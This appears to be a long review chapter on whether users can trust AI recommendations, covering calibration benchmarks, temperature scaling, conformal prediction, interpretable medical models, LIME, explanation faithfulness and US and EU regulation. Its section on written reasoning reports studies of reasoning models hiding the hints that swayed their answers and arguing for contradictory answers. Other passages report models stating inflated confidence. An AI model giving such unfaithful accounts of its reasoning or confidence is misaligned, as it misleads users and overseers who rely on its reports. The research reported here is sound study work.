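ConfidenceBench is a set of 200 multiple-choice questions that test whether language models state reliable confidence. Some questions need spatial reasoning or exact arithmetic. Others ask for one particular word in a famous book, or for a fact that hardly anyone could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues report in *Confidence Bench* (2026) that 15 models answered the whole set three times, giving a probability with each answer.

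The most accurate model was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which was right on 82.7% of questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 76.0% but narrowly came first on the Brier score, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues use as their main measure of calibration. Both models scored 0.103 after rounding. Claude's ECE was also slightly lower, at 0.069 against 0.086, but the scores varied by about that much between runs. The contrast was clearer for a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, who was right on only 70.5% of questions but had the lowest ECE of all, 0.053.

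Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected Brier score of someone who guesses among the four options and always states 25% confidence. A score worse than this doesn't necessarily mean a model is poorly calibrated. A model that was right 60% of the time and always stated 60% would be perfectly calibrated but score 0.24, because the Brier score is worse when outcomes are close to 50/50, even for a calibrated model.

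A fairer test compares each model's score with the score it would get by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Two of the five models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, beat this baseline. Gemini 2.5 Pro is about level with it, and Claude Sonnet 4 is slightly worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is much worse, scoring 0.367 against a baseline of 0.247 (lower is better).

Language models tend to be most overconfident when a task is hard. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and found that they averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. In one test, models estimated a person's age at death from the person's sex and an age already reached, then gave the chance that the estimate was within a certain number of years of the actual age. Life tables supply the true chance.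 On average, the models gave a 34.2% chance of being within one year, when the true chance was 9.6%. They were underconfident about being within 20 years, giving an average of 80.5% when the true chance was 92.0%.

Michael and colleagues describe the same pattern in people and attribute it to a lack of sensitivity to difficulty, meaning that confidence changes less than accuracy as difficulty changes. This fits the conjecture study, whose problems were extremely hard. Forecasting real events is also hard. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five models on 300 questions from a prediction market and found ECEs from 0.120 to 0.395. Only one model beat a forecast that always gave the base rate.

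Newer models vary widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had models answer 41 finance and insurance questions from a folder of documents, three times each. When the folder held only the relevant documents, Claude Fable 5 stated a confidence of at least 90% for 97 answers. Its confidence in those answers averaged 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers, with an average of 98.5%, but 82.9% were right, so its confidence scores would have given users almost no help in deciding which answers to check.

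Adding irrelevant documents to the folder made Fable 5 mildly overconfident as well. Answers in its top confidence band averaged 93.5% confidence but were right 88.9% of the time. The gaps between confidence and accuracy may be smaller than measured, because Sánchez later found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong for their wording.

Calibration becomes harder to test as models improve. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) could not estimate how well GPT-6 Sol's confidence separated right from wrong answers on one set of specialist examination questions, because the model made fewer than five mistakes. If a model is wrong once in 100 answers, it takes thousands of questions to test whether its errors come with lower confidence.

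Developers seldom give users even this much information. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine include results on dozens of tests of ability and safety, but none includes a calibration score. OpenAI did publish one for GPT-4, which showed that the later stages of training had made the model's calibration worse.

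Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense think benchmark scoring is part of the cause. Most benchmarks give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Developers who train models to do well on these benchmarks are therefore training them to guess.

### Correcting overconfident probabilities

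Developers can often correct a model's probabilities without retraining it. The usual method is temperature scaling. A model computes a raw score z for each option and converts the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z). Temperature scaling first divides each score by a number T, which makes the probabilities proportional to exp(z/T). Developers choose the T that best fits labelled cases kept out of training.

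A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. With two options and a T of 2, the new odds are the square root of the old ones. A probability of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1), and 99% becomes about 91%. The most probable option stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) applies the method to 554 placements that GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, made in a collaborative task. The model was right 53% of the time, but its average probability was 97%. Scaling with a T of 16.5 made the probabilities far less misleading, lowering their average to 53% and the ECE from 0.442 to 0.157, but it did not make them informative. The AUROC changed little, from 0.644 to 0.623. The Brier score improved from 0.439 to 0.271, but stating 53% every time would have scored better, at about 0.249.

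Another approach is to train models to state better probabilities. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that gave a point for each right answer and subtracted the Brier score. The model's ECE fell, but its AUROC did not rise. Before this training, the model had stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its answers, so during training it rarely gave a low figure and had little chance to learn when one was appropriate. When Wang and colleagues trained the model on examples covering the whole range of confidence before applying the reward, both measures improved.

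For some models, internal activity may predict accuracy better than the confidence they state. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three families of small open models. They could predict fairly well from one model's internal activity how often it would answer a question correctly. The pattern of activity that predicted accuracy was almost unrelated to the pattern behind the model's stated confidence. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal signal reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. It is not known whether the same is true of much larger models.

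A correction made on one kind of case may not hold for another. Jev's ECE was 0.063 on examination questions but 0.141 on questions about research abstracts. Anyone using a model for a new task or in a new place needs to check its calibration in that setting, just as hospitals had to set their own alert thresholds for the Epic sepsis model.

### Calibration within groups

A model can be calibrated over a whole population and badly wrong about part of it. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of a disease, and 200 of them develop it, so the forecast matches the overall rate. If 100 of the patients have a certain medical history and 65 of those fall ill, the risk was 65% for that group and 15% for everyone else. A doctor who knew a patient's history would be wrong to rely on the 20%.

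Multicalibration, a stricter standard, deals with this problem by requiring a model to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, such as women, people over 70 and people with diabetes. The groups may overlap, so the same patient can belong to all three.

A simple procedure achieves this. Developers look for a group in which patients with a given forecast fall ill more or less often than the forecast implies, shift those patients' forecasts by the size of the gap, and search again. Each shift lowers the Brier score by the share of patients affected times the square of the gap. In the example, raising the forecast for the 100 patients from 20% to 65% lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.45², or about 0.02. The score cannot fall below zero, so the search must end after a limited number of sizeable corrections.

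Multicalibration partly solves the reference class problem, because nobody has to choose a single group for the patient. It protects only groups that somebody thought to include and that contain enough patients to measure, so it may still miss patients with a rare combination of conditions.

### Sets of answers with a guaranteed error rate

By contrast, conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set or range of answers that contains the truth at a rate the user chooses. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) begins with a version that works for any model.

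Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts how many days patients will stay, and 99 past patients whose records played no part in building it. For a 90% guarantee, the hospital would:

1. Compute the size of the model's error for each of the 99 patients.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th, say 2.5 days.
3. Give each new patient a range of 2.5 days either side of the model's prediction.

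The range will contain the patient's actual stay at least 90% of the time. If the new patient comes from the same source as the other 99, her error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90. This is true however the model works and however good it is, although a poor model gives wide ranges.

For diagnoses, the output is a list. A model might return only "flu" for a typical patient, and "flu, pneumonia or heart failure" for a puzzling one. A doctor who sees a long list knows that the model could not narrow down the diagnosis.

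The 90% guarantee is an average over patients, so it can hide the same problem as an accuracy figure. Model B from the earlier example was right for 90% of all patients, so its single diagnoses would already satisfy the guarantee, even though they would be wrong for most patients with the rare form of the disease. Hospitals can run the procedure separately for each group if they have enough past cases from each and can tell which group a new patient belongs to.

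### What no method can guarantee for one person

A patient would like a 90% guarantee that holds for people exactly like her. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this is impossible without further assumptions when patients differ on continuous measurements such as weight or blood pressure. No hospital has records of anyone with precisely her measurements, so the data cannot rule out that such people are an exception to every pattern found so far. A method that allowed for every such possibility would give ranges too wide to be useful. Assuming that similar patients have similar risks makes narrower ranges possible, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption being true.

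An individual may not even have a true probability. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) describes two worlds. In one, the chance of rain is 50% every day. In the other, God picked half of all days at random before time began and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. Weather records would look the same in both worlds, so no amount of past data could show whether tomorrow's chance of rain is 50% or already fixed at 0% or 100%.

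In practice, two models can both be calibrated within a long list of groups and still disagree sharply about many of the people in them. If one model recommends preventive surgery and the other recommends against it, the patient may reasonably question acting on either recommendation.

Defenders of probabilities reply that good decisions do not require a true probability for each person. If a calibrated model gives 1,000 patients a 10% risk of cancer, about 100 of them have cancer. A surgeon who has only the forecasts can keep total harm as low as possible by following the cost rule. If she knows another fact about a patient, multicalibration lets her still rely on the forecast, as long as the developers used that fact to define one of their groups.

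Roth and colleagues add that developers can resolve large disagreements between models. Suppose two models differ by at least five percentage points on many people. Developers can split those people by which model gives the higher risk and take the larger group. The models' average forecasts for this group must differ by at least five points, so at least one average must differ from the share who actually fall ill. If one model averages 30%, the other 50%, and 48% fall ill, developers would raise the first model's forecasts for the group by 18 points. Each correction makes one of the models more accurate, and repeating the process soon leaves them agreeing about nearly everyone. Even when they agree, both may still be wrong about a particular person.

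The models will still differ on a few people. Roth and colleagues imagine one such person, Kasey, who has little reason to care that the models agree about the other 99%. They suggest giving these people the benefit of the doubt or sending their cases to a panel of experts, which is feasible because there are so few. Since the two probabilities are what is in dispute, the panel would need other grounds for deciding Kasey's case.

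## The view that each recommendation needs reasons people can judge

A panel choosing between two conflicting risk estimates for one person could start by asking what each model relied on. If one model used a blood sample that the laboratory has since found to be spoiled, the panel can discount that model's estimate.

The general argument for requiring reasons is that users know things that are missing from the data on which developers test a model, and they can apply that knowledge only if they can see why the model recommends something. In the earlier example of a model that used patients' addresses to settle doubtful cancer scans, a local doctor would know that the toxic factory had closed, but she could use that fact to correct the model only if she knew that it took addresses into account. Neither a good validation record nor a probability that was well calibrated while the factory was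 open would help her.

Developers can supply reasons by building an interpretable model, which is simple enough for people to follow how it reaches its output, or by keeping a black box and adding a post-hoc explanation. That explanation typically comes from a second, simpler program that imitates the black box's outputs. Durán and Jongsma's objection, that a doctor cannot tell whether the second program matches the black box, applies mainly to post-hoc explanations.

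### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. Its models predicted each patient's probability of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks, which are black boxes, did best. On one set of patients, they reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler and more readable method.

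The researchers nevertheless decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why. A less accurate system in the same project produced readable rules, and one of them predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other pneumonia patients.

The rule accurately described the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that kept asthmatics alive.

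Ordinary testing could not have exposed this problem. The asthmatics in the held-out test set had received the same intensive care, so a model that gave them a low risk would have scored well and could have been perfectly calibrated. Such a model correctly predicts the risk of death under the usual care, but the hospital needed to know the risk for a patient it sent home. External validation would probably have missed the problem too, since other hospitals also treat asthmatics with pneumonia aggressively. A randomised trial might have revealed it, but only by sending some asthmatics home.

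The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without asthmatic patients. But they worried that they could not find out what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive unusually aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The project went ahead with logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could see this and correct it by changing one number.

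### How an additive model reaches a prediction

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a more flexible kind of readable model, the generalized additive model. For a patient with probability of death p, it has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ).

Each x is one fact about the patient, such as age or temperature, and each f is a curve that the model learns from the data. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of dying. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line. Because each curve depends on only one fact, anyone can plot it and read off how many points a given age or temperature adds to the total.

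Caruana and colleagues also let the model include terms of the form f(xᵢ, xⱼ) for a few pairs of facts, and people can read each term as a coloured map. One such term covers age and cancer. Among patients without cancer, risk rises with age, but among those with cancer, it is highest for the youngest.

An example shows how a doctor could use the model. About one in ten patients in such data die, so the starting score is about −2.2, the natural log of one-to-nine odds. The model adds roughly 0.35 for a patient aged 86 and at least 1 for a fever above 41.5°C. If such a patient is otherwise average, the total is −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, which is a probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.85), or about 30%. If the doctor then learns that the thermometer was faulty, she can remove the temperature term herself, which leaves −1.85 and a probability of about 14%.

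The data covered 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, 4,352 of whom formed the test set. On the test patients, the additive model with pairs had an AUROC of 0.858. Logistic regression scored 0.843, and two opaque methods that combine many decision trees scored 0.846 and 0.849. The 1990s neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so they were roughly level with the additive model. The differences are small, but in this case making the model readable did not reduce accuracy.

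The new model had learned the asthma pattern as well. It also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains these patterns too. Another graph revealed a fault in the records. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and the researchers found that no patients had a recorded rate in that range. The dataset recorded normal and unmeasured heart rates as zero, and 91% of patients had a zero.

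A determined doctor could study all of a model with 56 graphs. A second model predicted which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days of leaving. It used 3,956 facts about each patient and had more than 4,000 terms. It was about as accurate as the best opaque method (AUROCs of 0.783 and 0.784), but nobody could read all of it, so Caruana and colleagues ranked the terms by how much each contributed to a particular patient's prediction. For one patient with a 93% predicted chance of returning, the six largest contributions all came from drugs, including cancer drugs, steroids and a treatment for nausea caused by chemotherapy. Together they added about 1.54 points, which multiplies the odds by 4.7. From these terms, a doctor would recognise a patient in aggressive treatment for a cancer that may not be responding.

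### Editing a model by hand

A hospital can repair the pneumonia model by deleting the asthma term or by changing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues say that deleting a term does not bias the model's predictions overall, because every term averages zero across the training patients.

The repaired model is safer, but it may well be less accurate on held-out patients, because the asthmatics among them did die less often. The repair may also be incomplete. The model has separate terms for wheezing and chronic lung disease, which tend to occur in the same people as asthma, so part of the pattern could survive in those terms.

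*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes software that lets doctors edit additive models by dragging and smoothing their curves. As the doctor works, the software shows how each change affects accuracy for all patients and for subgroups such as women. It also logs each change so that anyone can review and undo it.

A physician on the team used the software on a model, built from the records of 26,564 young patients, that predicts which children should receive treatment for sepsis. The model's predicted risk peaked at a body temperature of about 96°F. There is no physiological reason for this peak, so the physician smoothed it away. Predicted risk also dipped between 103°F and 104°F. The team thought this might reflect doctors waiting to see whether medicine would bring the fever down before treating for sepsis. The physician flattened the dip, concerned that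 it would make sick children look healthier than they were.

These edits are only as good as the knowledge behind them. The same model gave the lowest risk to children who breathed about five times a minute less than the official normal rate, which looked odd but turned out to be sensible. Wang and colleagues point out that healthy adults breathe at the lower end of the official range, so the model had probably learned a realistic picture of normal breathing. An editor who didn't know this might have removed the pattern by mistake. Convincing reasons can also be wrong, as surgeons' reasons for radical mastectomy were, so a hospital should look for evidence before it trusts an edit. Such evidence existed in the pneumonia case, because hospital records show who went to intensive care.

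### How LIME explains a single prediction

Additive models suit records in which each entry means something to a doctor. They are of little use for photographs, where the inputs are millions of individual pixels. For such cases, Ribeiro and colleagues developed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which produces a post-hoc explanation for any classifier without access to its internals. LIME approximates the classifier's behaviour near one case with a simple model, in the following steps.

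1. Divide the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of the parts missing. In a text the words disappear, and in an image the patches turn grey.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original. A copy at distance D gets the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where σ controls how quickly the weight falls off.
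5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from which parts are present, using no more than a set number of parts, such as ten.

Let f(z) be the classifier's probability for copy z, g(z) the linear model's prediction and w(z) the copy's weight. LIME chooses the g that minimizes the sum of w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² within the limit on parts. The limit matters because people can't take in an explanation with a thousand entries.

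Suppose a classifier gives an online post a 90% probability of being about atheism. Removing the word "Posting" lowers that probability by about 50 percentage points, whatever else is missing, and removing "God" raises it by about five. The linear model will give "Posting" a weight of about +0.5 and "God" about −0.05. A reader can see that the classifier is relying on a word that has nothing to do with religion.

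Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME cannot explain everything. If a classifier labels photographs "retro" because they have a brown tint, no selection of patches can explain the label, because the tint is in all of them. If the classifier's output depends on complicated combinations of parts, even among cases close to the original, no linear model will fit it well. LIME also relies on altered copies, and a photograph with half its patches greyed out is unlike any ordinary photograph, so the classifier's response to it may reveal little about how it handles real ones.

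### What the LIME experiments found

Ribeiro and colleagues used the classifier of posts about Christianity and atheism, which relied on the word "Posting", to compare explanations with accuracy figures. They trained a second version on posts from which they had removed many of the misleading words, then tested both versions on 1,638 web pages, half about each subject.

| | Original classifier | Cleaned classifier |
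|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out posts | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| Accuracy on new web pages | 57.3% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the original classifier, which did little better than chance on the new pages. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people online who knew something about religion but were not machine learning experts. Participants saw a handful of posts, with the words each classifier had relied on, and were asked which classifier would do better in the real world. Most chose the cleaned one. Every group saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment does not show how well people would have chosen from the posts alone.

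Other recruits improved the original classifier by marking words for deletion. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work in total and removed about 200 words. The resulting classifiers were much more accurate on the new web pages, which the recruits had never seen. The recruits relied on knowing which words had to do with religion.

In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to call an animal a wolf if the background was snowy. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The students then saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow.

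| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The result is good evidence that explanations can help trained people find a shortcut a classifier relies on, but weaker evidence that explanations improve trust in general, because the students saw only a bad classifier. A method that made people suspicious of every classifier would have produced the same fall in trust.

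Both experiments also concern trust in a model rather than in a single prediction, where an explanation can mislead even when it is accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on a picture of an acoustic guitar that Google's Inception network had labelled "electric guitar". The explanation highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have. They comment that such an explanation increases trust in the classifier because it shows that the classifier was behaving reasonably. That may be a fair judgement of the classifier, but a user who accepted every label with a sensible reason behind it would have accepted a wrong one. Many later experiments have examined the separate question of whether explanations help users reject wrong advice.

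### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation can help a user judge a recommendation only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what determined the output. Faithfulness is hard to test because people use post-hoc explanations when nobody knows what determined the output.

Ribeiro and colleagues avoided the difficulty by applying LIME to classifiers that people can read. They trained two simple kinds of classifier to label book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, and allowed each to use at most ten words per review. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. However, the test does not penalise LIME for listing words that the classifier ignored, and it measures success on simple classifiers, although people need explanations for complicated ones.

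Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues devised a test for explanations of complicated models in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map colours the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a neural network. The researchers replaced the network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned remained. A faithful map should then change completely. Some methods passed, but the maps from two popular ones, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed when the network's upper layers became random. Those maps mostly traced the edges of objects. They looked convincing because people also pay attention to outlines, and a doctor looking at one could not have told that it contained almost no information about the network.

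Passing this check does not prove that a method is faithful. It only rules out methods whose output barely depends on the model.

### Written reasoning from language models

Language models can write explanations in ordinary prose. So-called reasoning models write out steps before they answer, and a user may assume these steps are the reasons behind the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether models' stated reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had presumably influenced it, so a faithful account would mention the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%.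 In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but not what had prompted it.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints, though much less often. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one film came out before another and whether it came out after. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. The rate ranged from 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini, a small model, to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on.

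The two sets of figures measure different things. Chen and colleagues measured how often the model's explanation mentioned an improper influence, counting only cases in which that influence had changed the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues counted one kind of contradiction among all the pairs they asked about. A model could do well on the second test because improper influences are rare in ordinary questions, even if its explanations omit most of those that occur. Both studies tested models that are now well over a year old, so their rates may not hold for current ones.

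Some written reasoning is useful whether or not it is faithful. If a model sets out the calculation of a drug dose, a pharmacist can check each line, and a correct calculation supports the dose however the model arrived at it. Faithfulness matters when readers cannot verify the argument on their own. A written case for rejecting a job applicant might cite real weaknesses in her record, yet the model might have overlooked the same weaknesses in another applicant. To find that out, an employer would need to know what drove the recommendation.

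### The charge of "ersatz understanding"

Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that post-hoc explanations give users "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand a black box better. The explanations come from a simple model that cannot perfectly match the complicated one it imitates, so the reasons a doctor reads may not be the reasons for the output. Babic and colleagues add that changing a few pixels of an image can produce a very different explanation, and that people readily turn a simple explanation into a story that suits what they already believe. An investigator who relied on such explanations after a mistake could look for the cause in the wrong place.

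Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, raised the same problem two years earlier in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). She recommends using interpretable models for such decisions. Babic and colleagues agree that these models avoid the problem, because people can read the same formula that makes the prediction.

Babic and colleagues disagree with her about how widely to apply this. Requiring interpretable models would mean giving up deep learning, the use of large neural networks, and whatever accuracy it adds. They think this loss is small for predictions from a modest number of meaningful medical records, which fits the pneumonia results, but may be large for images and genetic sequences. For a system that detects irregular heart rhythms, they would choose the more accurate black box and test it in clinical trials. But if a system decided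 which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines, they would prefer an interpretable model even if it were somewhat less accurate, because people competing for treatment should be able to know the rules in advance.

Interpretable models do not prevent every false impression either. In the pneumonia model, the risk added by age jumps at 67. Caruana and colleagues wonder whether retirement is responsible, perhaps because it changes people's health insurance, but say the jump could also be a quirk of the data. A reader can be certain from the graph that the model adds risk at 67 but may still be wrong about why. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading such graphs as statements about causes.

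The charge is weakest when developers treat explanations as clues. LIME's output suggested that the religion classifier relied on the word "Posting". Ribeiro and colleagues could then count how often the word appeared in each group of training posts, and they confirmed that the classifier was poor by testing it on the new web pages. Neither check required LIME to be perfectly faithful. Babic and colleagues accept this use of explanations in research. The charge remains serious for doctors, because they can seldom run such checks when deciding about a single patient.

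They also suggest letting users change a patient's details to see how the output changes. A doctor could replace a high temperature with a normal one and see how the predicted risk changes. The result comes directly from the black box, so it avoids the errors a second model could introduce in explaining it, but the doctor learns only about the changes she thinks to try.

### What American law requires

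The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as a medical device. A 2016 statute exempts software that advises health professionals if it meets four conditions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from medical information of the kind found in patients' records and clinical guidelines, and it must support a professional's judgement without replacing it. Fourth, developers must intend the software to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendations themselves.

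To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the software, what data they used and how well it performed. The software should also display the relevant facts about the patient and point out anything missing or unexpected. The FDA says doctors will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. The FDA's guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the statute in other ways.

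The FDA's idea of a "basis" is broader than the reasons in an additive model because it includes validation results. It does not rule out black boxes as such. A developer may state that the software uses machine learning, provided the description is detailed enough for the intended users.

The FDA holds that software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth condition, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for a recommendation. The agency is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, which it says increases under time pressure. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts may escape regulation as a device, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours does not. The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support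 (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not specified when a decision counts as time-critical.

Developers can still sell software that fails a condition, but they must follow the rules for devices. The mammography software in the Swedish trial would be a device in the United States however well its makers explained it, because it analyses images. Device rules do not guarantee strong evidence of benefit. Babic and colleagues reported in 2021 that most AI devices had reached the American market through a route where the developer must show substantial equivalence to a device already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. A doctor could therefore use a system without reasons she can review or proof that it helps patients.

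### The European right to an explanation

*Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), part of the European Union's AI Act, gives a person affected by a decision the right to demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The duty to explain falls on the organisation that used the system, such as an employer, rather than on the system's developer.

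The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The system's use must also be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which covers fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Most diagnostic software is not on the list, because the Act classes it as high-risk on a different ground, as part of a regulated product. A patient could therefore seldom use Article 86 to ask why a model recommended an operation.

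The article covers fully automatic decisions and those a person made with the help of an AI system. It does not explicitly require an account of the model's internal workings. A rejected job applicant might learn that her score fell below a cut-off and which qualifications the employer considered, but not how the model combined them. The article also sets no test of faithfulness, so it leaves open how to establish that an explanation is true.

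The right took effect on 2 August 2026, but its practical force is uncertain. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms that the Act's general starting date did not move. An amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left Article 86 unchanged but postponed most rules on listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, including the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. A company could argue that Article 86 applies to no systems until then. Systems already on the market by that date come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

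## The view that each recommendation should be checked on its own

Users can judge a recommendation by the reasons for it, but they can test some recommendations without knowing any reasons. If a model factors 8,051 as 83 times 97, anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two numbers. The check works regardless of how the model found the factors or how often it is wrong about other numbers.

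A case-level check is a test that a user or a program applies to one recommendation to decide whether to accept it, reject it or send it for review. Suppose a model is right in a share p of cases. Every right recommendation passes the check, and so does a share f of the wrong ones. The chance that a recommendation is right once it has passed is then

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

| Share of wrong recommendations that pass | Model right 90% of the time | Model right 10% of the time |
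|---|---|---|
| 100% (no check) | 90% | 10% |
| 5% | 99.4% | 69% |
| 0.1% | 99.99% | 99.1% |

A model's average record matters less when the check on each recommendation is stricter. The language model in the conjecture study solved only about a tenth of its problems, but that rate is no reason to doubt its nine computer-checked proofs.

Few checks are as strict as a proof checker. A direct check tests the recommendation itself, as when someone multiplies proposed factors to verify a factorization. An indirect check looks for signs that the model is unreliable on this particular case. Users often have only indirect checks when nobody can test the answer in time.

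### Resemblance to the training data

A model learns from examples, so users have less reason to trust it on a case unlike any of them. *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (Shahbazi and Asudeh, 2022) turns this idea into a "distrust" score, based on a fixed number of the training cases most similar to the new one, say 50. If some of those 50 are far from the new case, the data represent it poorly. If their outcomes are very mixed, the right answer is uncertain even where data are plentiful. The score combines the probabilities of these two problems. Shahbazi and Asudeh found that models did worse on cases with higher distrust, across several kinds of data and model.

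The score depends on the data and on how researchers measure similarity, so with a given measure it is the same for every model trained on the same data. Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, point out that numerical distance often fails to reflect what a model has learned to treat as similar. For example, two photographs of the same mole can differ in nearly every pixel if one is slightly shifted.

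### How the prediction would change with different training data

Schulam and Saria's own method, resampling uncertainty estimation (RUE), estimates how much a prediction depends on which cases happened to be in the training set. The standard way to measure this is the bootstrap, in which statisticians draw many new training sets at random from the original, allowing repeats, and train a new model on each. If the new models give very different predictions for a patient, the original prediction was partly due to chance.

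Training hundreds of models is expensive, and a hospital that bought a finished model may be unable to do it. RUE estimates the result from the finished model and its training data:

1. Draw as many cases as the training set contains, at random and with repeats. Let w list how many times each case was drawn.
2. Estimate the numbers that the model would have learned from this sample as θ* = θ − H⁻¹L(w − 1), where θ stands for the numbers it actually learned.
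3. Predict the new case with θ*.
4. Repeat many times and take the standard deviation of the predictions as the uncertainty score.

L measures how each training case's error responds to small changes in the model's parameters. H measures how sharply the total error curves around θ. Where it curves sharply, the data constrain the parameters tightly, so a new sample hardly changes them.

Suppose four resampled models predict that one patient will stay in hospital for 4.8, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.1 days, and that another will stay for 2, 4, 5 and 9 days. The average is five days for both patients, but the standard deviation is about 0.1 days for the first and 2.5 for the second. A ward manager planning beds should rely only on the first prediction.

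Schulam and Saria show that, with enough training data, the square of the score is roughly a weighted sum of the model's squared errors on its training cases, with more weight on cases more similar to the new one. Similarity depends on how the model treats the cases, which avoids the problem with the two photographs. The score is therefore high when the model did badly on similar cases, and it also tends to be high when the training data contain little information about such cases.

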